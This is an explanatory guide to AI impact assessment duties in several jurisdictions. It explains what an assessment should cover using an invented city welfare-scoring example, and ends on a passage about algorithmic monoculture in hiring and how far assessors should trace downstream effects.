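# Impact assessments for AI systems: what they must cover, how long they take, and how deep they should go

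## What is an AI impact assessment, and who has to do one?

An AI impact assessment is a structured study of how an AI system is likely to affect people and society, and of what the organisation using it will do about the harmful effects. The organisation does the study before it starts using the system and updates it afterwards. Federal departments in Canada and federal agencies in the United States must already do one for some of their systems. Australian agencies are phasing in the practice, and the European Union will require it of many public bodies, and of some banks and insurers, from December 2027. How thorough the study should be, and how much staff time it should take, depends on how badly the system could harm someone and how many people it affects.

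### A city and its welfare applications

Suppose that a city receives 20,000 welfare applications a year and has enough caseworkers to check 2,000 of them closely. Until now it has drawn the 2,000 at random and found something wrong in about 150. A company offers software that scores every application and flags the 2,000 that most resemble past cases of error or fraud. In a trial year, 600 of the flagged applications contain a mistake or a false statement and 1,400 are in order. Payment waits in every case until the check is over. (All these figures are invented.)

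The software finds four times as many faulty applications as the lottery did and delays fewer correct ones, 1,400 against 1,850. An impact assessment has to record those gains, but it also has to cover whose applications are delayed. The lottery spread its delays evenly, whereas the software may mostly delay single parents, or recent immigrants whose papers look unusual. The assessors need to find out how many weeks these households wait and what they live on, whether caseworkers read a flagged file with more suspicion, and whether applicants can learn why the money is late and object. They then set out what the city will do in response. It might keep paying while a check runs, limit each check to ten days, or decide against using the software.

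Part of an impact assessment is comparing the AI system with the existing method. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, requires US agencies to state a system's expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes".

A model evaluation is narrower than an impact assessment. It measures what a model can do and how often it errs. For the city, it would show that 600 of 2,000 flags were correct, and perhaps give separate error rates for men and women. The assessors need those numbers, but testing the software can't show them how long a family can go without rent money. Vought's memorandum requires both testing and an impact assessment before deployment, as separate duties. An agency that cannot see a supplier's code or data must find another way to test, such as querying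 the service and observing the outputs.

An audit checks a system, or the organisation running it, against an existing standard. If the law capped the difference between the flag rates of two ethnic groups, an auditor could tell the city whether its software stayed under the cap. Someone doing an impact assessment has to work out which differences matter, often where no cap exists. California's privacy regulator treats the two separately. According to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses certify their cybersecurity audits on one timetable and attest to their risk assessments on another. But an assessment can include a small element of audit. Vought's memorandum requires a reviewer from the agency who had no part in developing the system to look for gaps in the assessment.

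A risk register is a running list of risks, each with a rating, an owner and a status. The city's register might have a row reading "correct applications delayed". The evidence for that row and the applicants' views belong in the assessment. Australian agencies also keep an internal register of AI uses. The Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* requires them to update this register, as well as the assessment itself, when a risk rating or an accountable owner changes.

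### Where the method comes from

Impact assessments are older than AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of a major action, such as a dam or a motorway, and of the alternatives to it, before they commit themselves. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that an agency that has properly examined the harm may still go ahead. Privacy law adopted the idea in the privacy impact assessments that US agencies have had to do since the E-Government Act of 2002, and in the data protection impact assessments of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Human rights policy is another source. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should identify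 the people their operations may harm, and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) discusses the roots of the EU's rights-based version. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments", in which public agencies would disclose their automated decision systems, assess them, invite public comment and let outside researchers examine them. Canada's Treasury Board issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making the following year. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire that supports the directive.

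Like NEPA, AI rules mostly require a process rather than a particular outcome. Vought's memorandum goes further on one point by requiring agencies to stop using any high-impact system whose risks they cannot properly mitigate.

### Provider, deployer, use case and risk

The city buys its software from a company, so each has part of the knowledge an assessment needs. The company knows what data went into the software, while the city knows who applies for welfare and how a late payment affects them. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the company is the provider because it develops the system and supplies it to others. The city is the deployer, defined as a person or body using an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's *Article 27*, the Act's provision on impact assessment, puts the duty on the deployer, who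 must take the provider's information into account. In similar cases, the deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one the provider made. If the city's own programmers had written the software, the city would be both provider and deployer.

Assessors usually work on one use case at a time, meaning one system used for one purpose in one setting. If the city later used the same software to choose which current benefit recipients to investigate for fraud, that would be a second use case and would need its own assessment, because a wrong flag could now lead to an accusation. Vought's memorandum treats a significant change of context, scope or purpose as a modification of the system, even if the code stays the same. This approach suits general-purpose models badly, because a company that releases a chatbot cannot know most of the ways people will use it.

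Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards are counted, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. In the city's case, the inherent risk is that a family with correct papers goes weeks without money. If the city keeps paying during checks, the residual risk shrinks to intrusive questions and a caseworker's suspicion, though the city loses some public money to false claims. An optimistic assessor can make almost any system look harmless by assuming that its safeguards will work. The Australian rules limit this problem by basing extra oversight on the inherent risk rating, with the residual risks reported alongside.

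### Who has to do one

Older guides to the subject are wrong about two jurisdictions, because both changed their law in 2026.

Colorado has dropped its plan to require impact assessments. Its 2024 AI act would have made them an annual duty, but the legislature replaced the act before it took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May. From 1 January 2027, deployers must notify people that they are dealing with an automated decision-making system and explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision. People may then ask for human review. Developers, Colorado's word for providers, must give deployers documentation on intended uses and known limitations, which is some of the information an assessment would need. The official summary lists no duty to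 write an assessment, and ArentFox Schiff's law firm briefing, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, confirms that the new law drops the annual requirement.

The European Union kept its requirement for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) but postponed it. The requirement, in Article 27 of the AI Act, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

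Article 27 covers fewer organisations than its name suggests. It applies to uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk in its Annex III, leaving out critical infrastructure, and among the deployers of those systems it binds only some:

- bodies governed by public law;
- private entities that provide public services, which the European Commission's *Recital 96* links to areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing;
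- any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

A private company that screens job applicants with AI therefore has a high-risk system but generally doesn't have to write a FRIA. A European city that uses welfare software very probably does, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits.

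Such a city may be able to comply later than the headline date. Under the amended transitional rule, the high-risk requirements do not apply to a design that was on the market before 2 December 2027 until its maker changes it significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A design counts as on the market from the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale. On this reading, a city that buys an unchanged 2026 product in 2028 could put off its assessment for two more years.

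The form is also unfinished. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission opened a draft questionnaire to comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to use the final version, but the 2026 amendment lets them refer to, or copy in, the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment they have already made.

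Five duties stood in early December 2026:

| Where | Who must assess | Dates | Who receives the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal departments, for automated decision systems | In force | The public, through a government website | Government of Canada |
| United States | Federal agencies, for high-impact uses | In force; agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document compliance | The White House budget office, in reviews or on request | Vought |
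| California | Businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant privacy risk | In force since 1 January 2026; first submissions due by 1 April 2028 | The state privacy agency, as an attestation and a summary | CPPA |
| Australia | Government agencies, for uses within the scope of the national policy | New uses: within 12 months of the policy taking effect; existing uses: by 30 April 2027 | The agency itself, which also reports high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency | Australian Government |
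| European Union | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | From 2 December 2027 | The national market surveillance authority | European Commission |

Canadian departments fill in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire, at the start of the design phase, when the answers can still shape the system. They fill it in again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what they built, and publish this second version in English and French. Canada is the only one of the five whose instrument generally requires departments to publish the full results, so researchers know more about Canadian assessments than about most others.

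In the United States, the duty applies to high-impact uses, where the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Such a use is high-impact even if a human signs off on the decision. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and its risk rules do not bind the intelligence agencies. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer may waive a requirement that would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days. If a high-impact system neither meets the rules nor qualifies for an exception, the agency must safely switch off the AI function.

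In Australia, agencies first screen every new AI use with a short, documented check of whether the policy covers it. If it does, they start the full assessment at the design stage and finish it before deployment. They may use the government's tool or an internal process that includes all the tool's provisions and rates risk at least as strictly. Agencies must also watch for changes they did not make, such as a supplier's update.

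California's requirement comes from privacy law, so it depends on what a business does with personal information, whether or not AI is involved. The state approved the rules on 22 September 2025 (CPPA, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*). According to FPF (2025), a think tank on privacy law, a business must finish the assessment before it begins the risky activity and must hand over the full report if the CPPA or the attorney general demands it.

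Only the European regime, of these five, would apply to the city with the welfare software. The Canadian, American and Australian rules bind national governments, and California's bind businesses. A city in Ontario or Ohio would have to check local law, or decide for itself to do an assessment. Organisations in that position can use a voluntary standard, ISO/IEC 42005:2025, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in May 2025. It gives guidance on when and how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, and how to document the result. A city can also write the standard into its purchasing terms to require the software company to supply information that the city's own assessors lack.

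## What must an assessment cover?

An assessor starts with what the system is for and ends with the conditions for switching it off. In between come the alternatives, the decision process that the system enters, the people it affects, its data and measured performance, the specific harms, human oversight, and complaint and redress. The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. The city with the welfare software cannot estimate the harm to single parents before it knows how many of them apply, and it cannot design a complaints procedure before it knows what caseworkers do with a flag. (All further figures about the city are invented too.)

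### Purpose, benefit and alternatives

The city has to name the problem it wants the software to solve and estimate how much would improve if the software worked. If the aim is to save public money, the city would look mainly for overpayments, but if the aim is to correct mistakes before families run up debts, it would also look for families who claim too little.

Showing a benefit requires a baseline, and the old lottery provides a good one. Caseworkers found faults in 150 of 2,000 randomly drawn applications, or 7.5%, which suggests about 1,500 faulty applications among all 20,000 (between 1,270 and 1,730, allowing for chance). The software found 600, or about 40% of them, compared with 10% for the lottery. The assessor then has to work out what the extra 450 are worth. If each one stops an overpayment of €400, they save €180,000 a year, well above a licence fee of €100,000. If two thirds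 are only missing signatures, the saving falls to €60,000 and the software costs more than it saves. For this reason, the US memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to summarise direct costs and expected savings, alongside the comparison with existing processes. Saying only that the software "makes checks more efficient" would be inadequate, because it gives no baseline and no amount.

The alternatives include doing without AI. If, say, half of the faulty applications contain the same error in the box for housing costs, a clearer form would prevent it without delaying anyone. Or the city could adopt a simple rule, such as checking every application whose stated rent exceeds the stated income. The assessor can test the rule on the 2,000 files from the last lottery, because caseworkers know which were faulty. If the rule flags 200 files and 50 are faulty, its hit rate is 25%, compared with 30%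 for the software, but staff can explain the rule to an applicant in one sentence.

M-25-21 also requires agencies to document the effects of not using AI. Those effects matter for the city too, because keeping the lottery would delay 1,850 correct applications a year.

Tick-boxes make it easy to answer a question about alternatives without giving evidence. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines a data protection assessment with a FRIA, has a yes-or-no box for whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results. A "no" is of little use unless the city also records which methods it tried and how well they worked.

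### The decision process and the people it affects

Article 27 of the AI Act requires the deployer to describe the processes in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so. For the city, that means describing what happens to an application from the day it arrives. The software scores it overnight. If it is among the 2,000 flagged, payment stops, the family gets a letter requesting more papers, and the file waits for a caseworker. An assessor can learn this by sitting with caseworkers and recording the date of each step in twenty real files.

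The assessment must cover the stop on payments, which causes most of the harm. The city imposes the stop under its own procedure, so testing the software would not reveal it. The supplier's brochure is accurate that the software "supports caseworkers in their decisions", but an assessor who copies that description will leave out the stop.

The assessor also needs to know which records the system can access. In *The FRIA is coming*, Vivek Kumar, a privacy and AI governance specialist, argues that most organisations neglect this. He says teams can usually describe the model, the vendor and the use case, but are much less certain what the system can read once they connect it to email, personnel files or legal documents. Kumar draws on conversations with such teams and has no survey figures, but an organisation can easily check its own system. If the city connects its software to a shared case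 database, an administrator can list the software's permissions and try to open a child protection file through it.

Next, the assessment must identify the people affected and estimate how many are in each group. Labels such as "all welfare applicants" or "vulnerable groups" are too broad to be useful. For example, of the 20,000 applications, 4,000 might come from single parents, 2,500 from people who need an interpreter, and 900 from people whose disability makes it hard to answer a letter within ten days. The list should also include children, who don't apply themselves, and families who are entitled to help but might not apply for fear of an accusation. Some of this information is in application records. Advice centres and former applicants can provide the rest, especially families whose payments the lottery delayed in earlier years.

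The Government of Canada tells departments to gather similar facts before they open the questionnaire, including clients' demographics, needs and possible barriers. It also treats service to disadvantaged groups, effects on people with disabilities and the chance that someone will exploit the system as early signs of risk.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act does not require deployers to consult the people affected, though the Act's preamble suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the provision's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards and calls for active participation. In the city's case, participation would provide missing evidence, because no database records what a family did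 about the rent during a four-week wait.

The software also affects the caseworkers. Their work may become harder if every file they see is suspicious, and managers could use the software's logs to compare their speed. Article 26 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest amendments, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

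### Data and measured performance

Suppose the supplier reports an accuracy of 88.5%. The figure is correct for the city's trial year. Out of 20,000 applications, the software wrongly flagged 1,400 and missed about 900 faulty ones. But only 7.5% of applications are faulty, so a program that never flagged anything would be 92.5% accurate. The city therefore can't judge the software by accuracy alone. It needs to know how often the software delays a correct application, how many faulty ones it misses, and how both rates differ between groups.

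If single parents make mistakes as often as everyone else, the trial year might look like this:

| | Single parents | Everyone else | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct applications | 3,700 | 14,800 | 18,500 |
| Correct applications delayed by the software | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Share of correct applications delayed by the software | 19% | 5% | 8% |
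| Share of correct applications delayed by the lottery | 10% | 10% | 10% |

On average, applicants are better off with the software than with the lottery, but single parents are worse off because their risk of a needless delay nearly doubles. A report that gave only the last column would show the average gain and omit the harm to single parents.

Small groups are harder to judge. If the city has 40 correct applications from recently arrived refugees and the software delays five of them, the measured rate is 12.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 27%. The assessor should report that range and look for other evidence, such as a review of the five files or results from a larger city. With so few cases, a test that finds no clear difference does not show that the software treats refugees like everyone else.

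The city also needs to find out where the supplier got its past cases of error and fraud, which only the supplier can tell it. If they came from cities where caseworkers chose whom to investigate, the software may have learned to repeat those caseworkers' choices. A city that investigated immigrants twice as often as other people would have found more errors among immigrants even if they made no more than anyone else. M-25-21 requires more than Article 27 on this point. Agencies must summarise the data used to design, train, test and operate the system, and explain why the data suit the purpose. Where relevant, they must also describe what the data contain about legally protected groups.

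### Harms and how each would come about

Weak assessments often contain entries such as "Risk: discrimination. Measure: we will monitor the system for bias", because such wording fits any system. Nobody could act on this entry, as it doesn't specify who would be harmed, how or when.

A better entry traces each step from the software's score to the harm a person suffers. For example, a single mother works different hours every week, so her payslips vary, and the software scores the variation as a sign of error. Her payment stops for four weeks during the check. Her rent is due in the second week and she has no savings, so she borrows at high interest or falls behind. The assessor can verify each step: whether irregular hours raise the score, how long checks last, what share of applicants have savings, and how many fall behind on rent. If 30% of the 700 single parents whose payments are wrongly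 delayed have no savings, 210 households a year would have to borrow or miss rent.

City staff could confirm or correct the story by phoning a hundred of the families whose correct applications the lottery delayed. Tracing the steps also helps the city choose a remedy. Continuing payments during a check would prevent the debt whatever the software does, while changing how the software reads payslips would help only this group.

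Other harms involve no money. A family may feel humiliated by a second demand for papers, or a caseworker may treat a flag as evidence of fraud. Failure or misuse can also cause harm, for example if the software flags nobody for a week after an update, or if a housing officer looks up the scores to choose between tenants.

Assessors who work from a list of rights are more likely to notice the less obvious effects. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guidance note for researchers seeking EU funding, gives the example of an educational companion robot. The values that the robot suggests to a child could affect the right to education, the rights of the child, freedom of thought and religion, and cultural and linguistic diversity. An assessor who considered only privacy would miss most of these effects. An annex gives similar examples for 35 articles of the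 EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though the note has no official force.

### Human oversight

To assess oversight, the assessor needs to establish who can overrule the software, at what stage, with what information and in how much time. Organisations often answer that "a human makes the final decision". In the city that would be accurate, but it would leave out the fact that payment stops before any human has looked at the file.

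A small experiment would give better evidence than a job description. The city could take 100 old files, show them with flags to one group of caseworkers and without flags to another, and count how many files each group judges faulty. If the first group finds 40 and the second 30, the flags are changing people's judgement. Managers can also check how often caseworkers clear flagged files and how long they spend on each one.

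Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 27 requires them only to describe how they carry out the oversight measures in the provider's instructions. A city could meet that requirement by copying a paragraph from the manual, so the assessor should also check the four conditions in Article 26. M-25-21 makes oversight a separate duty from the assessment and requires periodic training for operators. Where practicable, agencies must also have a fail-safe that limits significant harm.

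### Complaint and redress

Applicants can object only once they know that something has happened. Article 26 requires deployers of systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that such a system is being used. The assessor has to read the letter the family will receive, which should state that software selected the application, which documents would settle the matter, whom to call, and whether payment can resume in the meantime.

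The complaints procedure is useful only if it is fast enough. If a check lasts four weeks and a complaint takes eight, every family will have its money, or a refusal, before anyone rules on the complaint. The city can find out whether the procedure works by looking at how many appeals it received in past years, how long they took and how many succeeded. It can also ask advice workers and a few former applicants to try the new procedure, starting from the letter. "Applicants may use the existing complaints procedure" is not an adequate answer unless someone has checked these things. M-25-21 lets agencies extend an existing appeals process to AI decisions, but it also requires timely human review and says the process should not burden people unnecessarily.

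Redress includes correcting the record. If the software learns from past flags, a family it wrongly flagged this year may get a higher score next year. The city should confirm that clearing a file also corrects the data the supplier uses.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

The city should decide before launch which results would lead it to suspend the software. It might do so if the software delays more than 12% of single parents' correct applications in any quarter, or if more than 5% of checks last longer than ten days. The plan needs to name an official who can suspend the software and a fallback, which here is the lottery. "We will review the system annually" is inadequate because it specifies neither what will be measured nor what result would lead to a change.

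If caseworkers check only flagged applications, monitoring will not reveal the faulty ones that the software misses. To find these, the city can also check a random sample of, say, 200 of the 18,000 unflagged applications. In the trial year, about 900 unflagged applications, or 5%, were faulty, so the sample should contain about ten faulty ones. If it contained thirty, the software would be getting worse, or applicants would have learned how to avoid a flag.

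Legal duties to update an assessment vary. Under Article 27, a deployer must update its assessment when it considers that one of the listed elements has changed. That gives the city a lot of discretion, but Article 26 limits it by requiring deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk as defined in Article 79 of the Act, even when used according to the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A city that reviews its software once a year should keep them for longer, as far as data protection law allows, or half the year's evidence may be gone. US agencies must include a schedule for reassessment in the assessment. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems with a high volume of cases, many clients or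 a fast-changing environment.

### How the official instruments compare

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act, wrote the draft FRIA questionnaire with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an advisory body. The Commission describes it as a set of questions that follow the six elements of Article 27(1). An accompanying explanatory notice gives guidance on who must do a FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer, by 4 December 2026, to try the draft on one of their own systems. It will also offer the final template as an online tool.

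The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024. Governments may use it or choose another method.

| Instrument | Status | What the assessment covers | Less common contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27(1), EU AI Act | Applies from 2 December 2027 | The deployer's process; period and frequency of use; groups affected; specific risks of harm; human oversight; response to harm, including governance and complaints | Frequency of use |
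| Draft FRIA template | Open to comment; compulsory once final | The six elements of Article 27(1), as questions | Room to reuse a data protection assessment |
| Canada's AIA | In force | Project; system; algorithm; decision; impacts; data; consultations; measures to reduce risk | Reasons for automating; ecosystems; duration and reversibility |
| M-25-21, United States | In force | Purpose and benefit; data and model capability; effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties; reassessment; costs; independent review; acceptance of risk | Effects of not using AI; savings; signature of the person who accepts the risk |
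| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | System and intended uses; data; model; deployment setting; interested parties; benefits and harms; measures in response | Benefits; foreseeable misuse |
| HUDERIA | Voluntary | Context; engagement with affected people; risks and impacts; mitigation and remedies | Whether AI suits the problem; effects on democracy |

All six cover the setting in which the system will operate, how it could harm people and the planned response. They agree less about data. Canada devotes 16 of its 65 risk questions to it, while Article 27 of the EU's AI Act does not list it, largely because the Act puts most duties about data quality on the provider. Both the European Union and the United States also set important requirements on monitoring and oversight outside the assessment, so a short list does not always mean light duties.

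Article 27 does not require an assessment to cover benefits. A European city could complete a lawful FRIA without recording that its software delays 450 fewer correct applications than the lottery did. Assessors who want to know whether a system is worth its risks have to add that comparison themselves. They also have to add alternatives to the system, although M-25-21 and HUDERIA each partly cover these and Canadian departments must explain why they want to automate.

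The Canadian questionnaire covers effects on the continuing health of ecosystems. Such environmental effects would hardly matter for the welfare software, but they could be the largest effects of a system that helps to decide on logging permits or water use.

The European, Canadian and American government instruments all lack a separate item for the deployer's own workers. Article 27's "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" can include them, if the assessor thinks of it.

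None of those three has a separate item for cumulative effects either. A single parent who submits a correct application every year faces a 19% chance of a needless delay each time. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one delay over five years is 65%, against 41% under the lottery. In practice the software would probably flag the same families each year, because their circumstances stay the same, so some would wait every year and others never. A family might also be delayed by similar programs at the housing office and the school meals service, but each assessor would record only the short delay at their own office. The frequency of use, which Article 27 requires, is a useful starting point for estimating delays over several years, but estimating the combined delay across offices would require them to share their records.

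*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, gives deployers more instruction than a list of elements. It divides the assessment into five phases, includes a questionnaire and is intended mainly for public authorities.

### Overlap with data protection assessments

The city will probably have to do both a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a DPIA when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. A program that scores 20,000 welfare applicants will usually meet that test. Both assessments must describe the system, its purpose and the people whose data it uses.

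Under the original AI Act, a FRIA would "complement" an existing DPIA. The 2026 amendment replaced that wording with permission to reuse parts of the DPIA, according to the version in Osborne Clarke. This saves the city from describing its software twice, but the city also risks copying the DPIA's account of what can go wrong.

In principle, a DPIA already covers all of a person's rights, but according to Mantelero's guidance note, assessors justify their conclusions in terms of data protection and overlook the others. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, quotes the note's finding from DPIA practice that "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited". The welfare case shows how this could happen. A careful DPIA would examine whether the city has a legal basis for the scoring, whether it needs bank statements,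 how long it keeps them, who can open a file and how applicants can correct an error. The city could do well on every point and still leave families without money for four weeks. That harm concerns social assistance and the welfare of children, each of which has its own article in the EU Charter.

The clearest example of a combined form is the 64-page template from DPD en xarxa in Catalonia. It opens with a shared description of the project, the data, the AI system and the organisations involved. A second part helps the user decide whether the law requires a DPIA, a FRIA or both. The data protection part then takes up 40 pages, and the FRIA takes up the last five. The FRIA has a planning and scoping questionnaire, followed by tables for rating and managing the risks.

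The page count exaggerates the imbalance, because the opening description serves both assessments and users can apply the same few rating tables to each right. But the data protection part does give more specific help, with separate headings for children's data, retention periods, the right to erasure and the opinions of the people concerned. The FRIA part has general headings, so users depend more on their own knowledge of which other rights are at stake. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) has since released a free program for this stage. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that it runs on ordinary desktop computers and rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

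It would be sensible to copy the factual description from the DPIA and write the section on harms afresh, starting from the households. The assessor can then check whether the DPIA already contains a remedy.

### How long should the list be?

People who favour a broad list argue that assessors overlook whatever a form leaves out. Interviews by FRA (2025) support this argument. Many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, and few are aware of the range of rights involved. A short form that relied on their judgement would probably produce the usual answers about privacy and bias.

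Evidence from lawmaking supports the same conclusion. FRA found that when EU countries assess how planned laws would affect human rights, they rarely consider the full range of rights and tend to concentrate on equality, gender or data protection. This is only indirect evidence about AI, but civil servants in the same kinds of ministries will write many of the FRIAs.

The argument against a broad list is that people with little time will fill it with stock phrases. The same FRA research also gives this argument some support. The European Commission requires a fundamental rights check for every legislative proposal, but some of these checks are superficial and others are missing. A long list also makes gaps harder to see. Canada's questionnaire has 106 questions, 65 on risk and 41 on mitigation, and a department that does not know an answer must select the option with the lowest score. Readers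 therefore cannot tell from the total whether a low score reflects low risk or missing information.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an assessment can cover many topics without examining each at length. Suppose the city's assessor has 40 hours and a list of 35 rights. Dividing the time evenly would give each right a little over an hour, too little to phone families or test caseworkers. But the assessor could first spend five minutes on each right, about three hours in all, to pick out the four that matter most. That would leave more than nine hours for each of the four. Mantelero divides the work similarly, with scoping and risk identification before detailed analysis.

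This approach fails if the first pass is careless, so the assessor should give a brief reason for every topic they rule out. For freedom of assembly, they might write "the software holds no data on membership, location or political activity" instead of "not applicable". A colleague who knows that the supplier has just added location data can then correct the entry. Having several people read the list helps for the same reason. The Government of Canada recommends a team from several disciplines and tells departments to involve their privacy office, lawyers, and specialists in diversity and inclusion. The lawyers should come in at the concept stage, before the department builds or buys anything.

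## How far should an assessment follow a system's downstream effects?

When the city's software wrongly stops a single mother's payment, her landlord goes without rent, a food bank feeds her children, and the housing office may open a file on her arrears. These are downstream effects, which arise after the output leaves the system, through decisions, later users or other systems. An assessor could spend months tracing them, so the assessment needs a stopping point.

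### The chain from model to society

The problem is clearer in hiring than in welfare because many employers buy the same product. For example, five hospitals in one region might use the same software to screen nursing applicants.

| Link in the chain | In this example | What they usually know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A company that trains a general-purpose language model | Training data, general test results | The model and its terms of use |
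| System provider | A vendor that builds the screening software on that model | How the software scores people, and results across all customers | Scoring, cut-offs, rules on retaking a test |
| Deployer | A hospital | The job, the applicants, what recruiters do with a score | Whether and how to use the software |
| Person decided about | A nurse | Her own record, but seldom the reason for a rejection | Where else she applies, and whether she objects |
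| Third parties and society | Her family, patients on understaffed wards, the public purse | Very little about the software | Little, except through regulators and courts |

A vendor that trains its own model occupies the first two positions at once.

### The same people rejected everywhere

In an invented example, 1,000 nurses apply to all five hospitals, and each hospital rejects 400 of them. If the hospitals used five unrelated methods, about 10 nurses would, by chance, get no interview anywhere. If all five used the same model and cut-off, the same 400 nurses would be rejected everywhere. Either way, the hospitals would send 2,000 rejections, and each hospital's own assessment would show a 40% rejection rate. If that rate were similar for every ethnic group, the assessment would raise no concerns.

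Researchers call this situation an algorithmic monoculture. The best evidence on it comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applicants. They played online games, and the vendor trained models to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in a job from that of random players. Each model then either recommended an applicant or did not. The paper counts "not recommended" as a rejection because recruiters were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

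Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the models had rejected people independently at the average rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences in rejection rates between positions. Bommasani and colleagues accounted for those differences and still found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected for all their positions than chance would predict. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

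For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies that did not all depend on one vendor. Total rejection was about as common in that experiment as expected by chance. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to count similar CVs as one applicant and the jobs were all entry-level.

Employers in the pymetrics data seldom used identical models. More often, different models used the same stored game results. Applicants could not replace these results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them throughout that time. Yet when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. People would still have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions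 had been independent.

The study has no independent measure of the applicants' ability, so it cannot show how many rejections were mistakes. It also covers a single vendor with an unusual method, and most of the applicants applied only once.

Economists and philosophers disagree about how bad a monoculture is. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that choose between a shared ranking of candidates and their own, less accurate rankings. The firms may hire weaker staff if they all use the shared ranking. In the model in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), sharing can hurt firms but make the average applicant better off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that the common objections to monoculture fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive. By contrast, *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites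 the argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if the decisions are accurate overall.

An average gain can occur even if 400 nurses get no interview. The hospitals' assessors don't have to settle the dispute, but whoever decides about the software should know that number.

### Three places to stop

Under a foreseeability test, the assessor includes whatever a sensible person would expect to follow. A hospital that knows its neighbours have bought the same software can expect them to reject the same nurses, so its assessment should cover the effect of being rejected by every nearby hospital. But the hospital can also foresee that some of these nurses will use up their savings and fall ill, and that wards will be short of staff, and the test sets no stopping point. It also lets hospitals leave out effects by never asking who else uses the software, unless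 it covers everything they could find out with reasonable effort.

A control test includes only the effects that the organisation could prevent. It should be read loosely enough to include total rejection, because one hospital can greatly reduce it without being able to tell others whom to interview. If the hospital switches to an unrelated method that also rejects 40%, the number of nurses without any interview falls from 400 to 160. The vendor has more control, since it could let people retake its test or base its models on different information.

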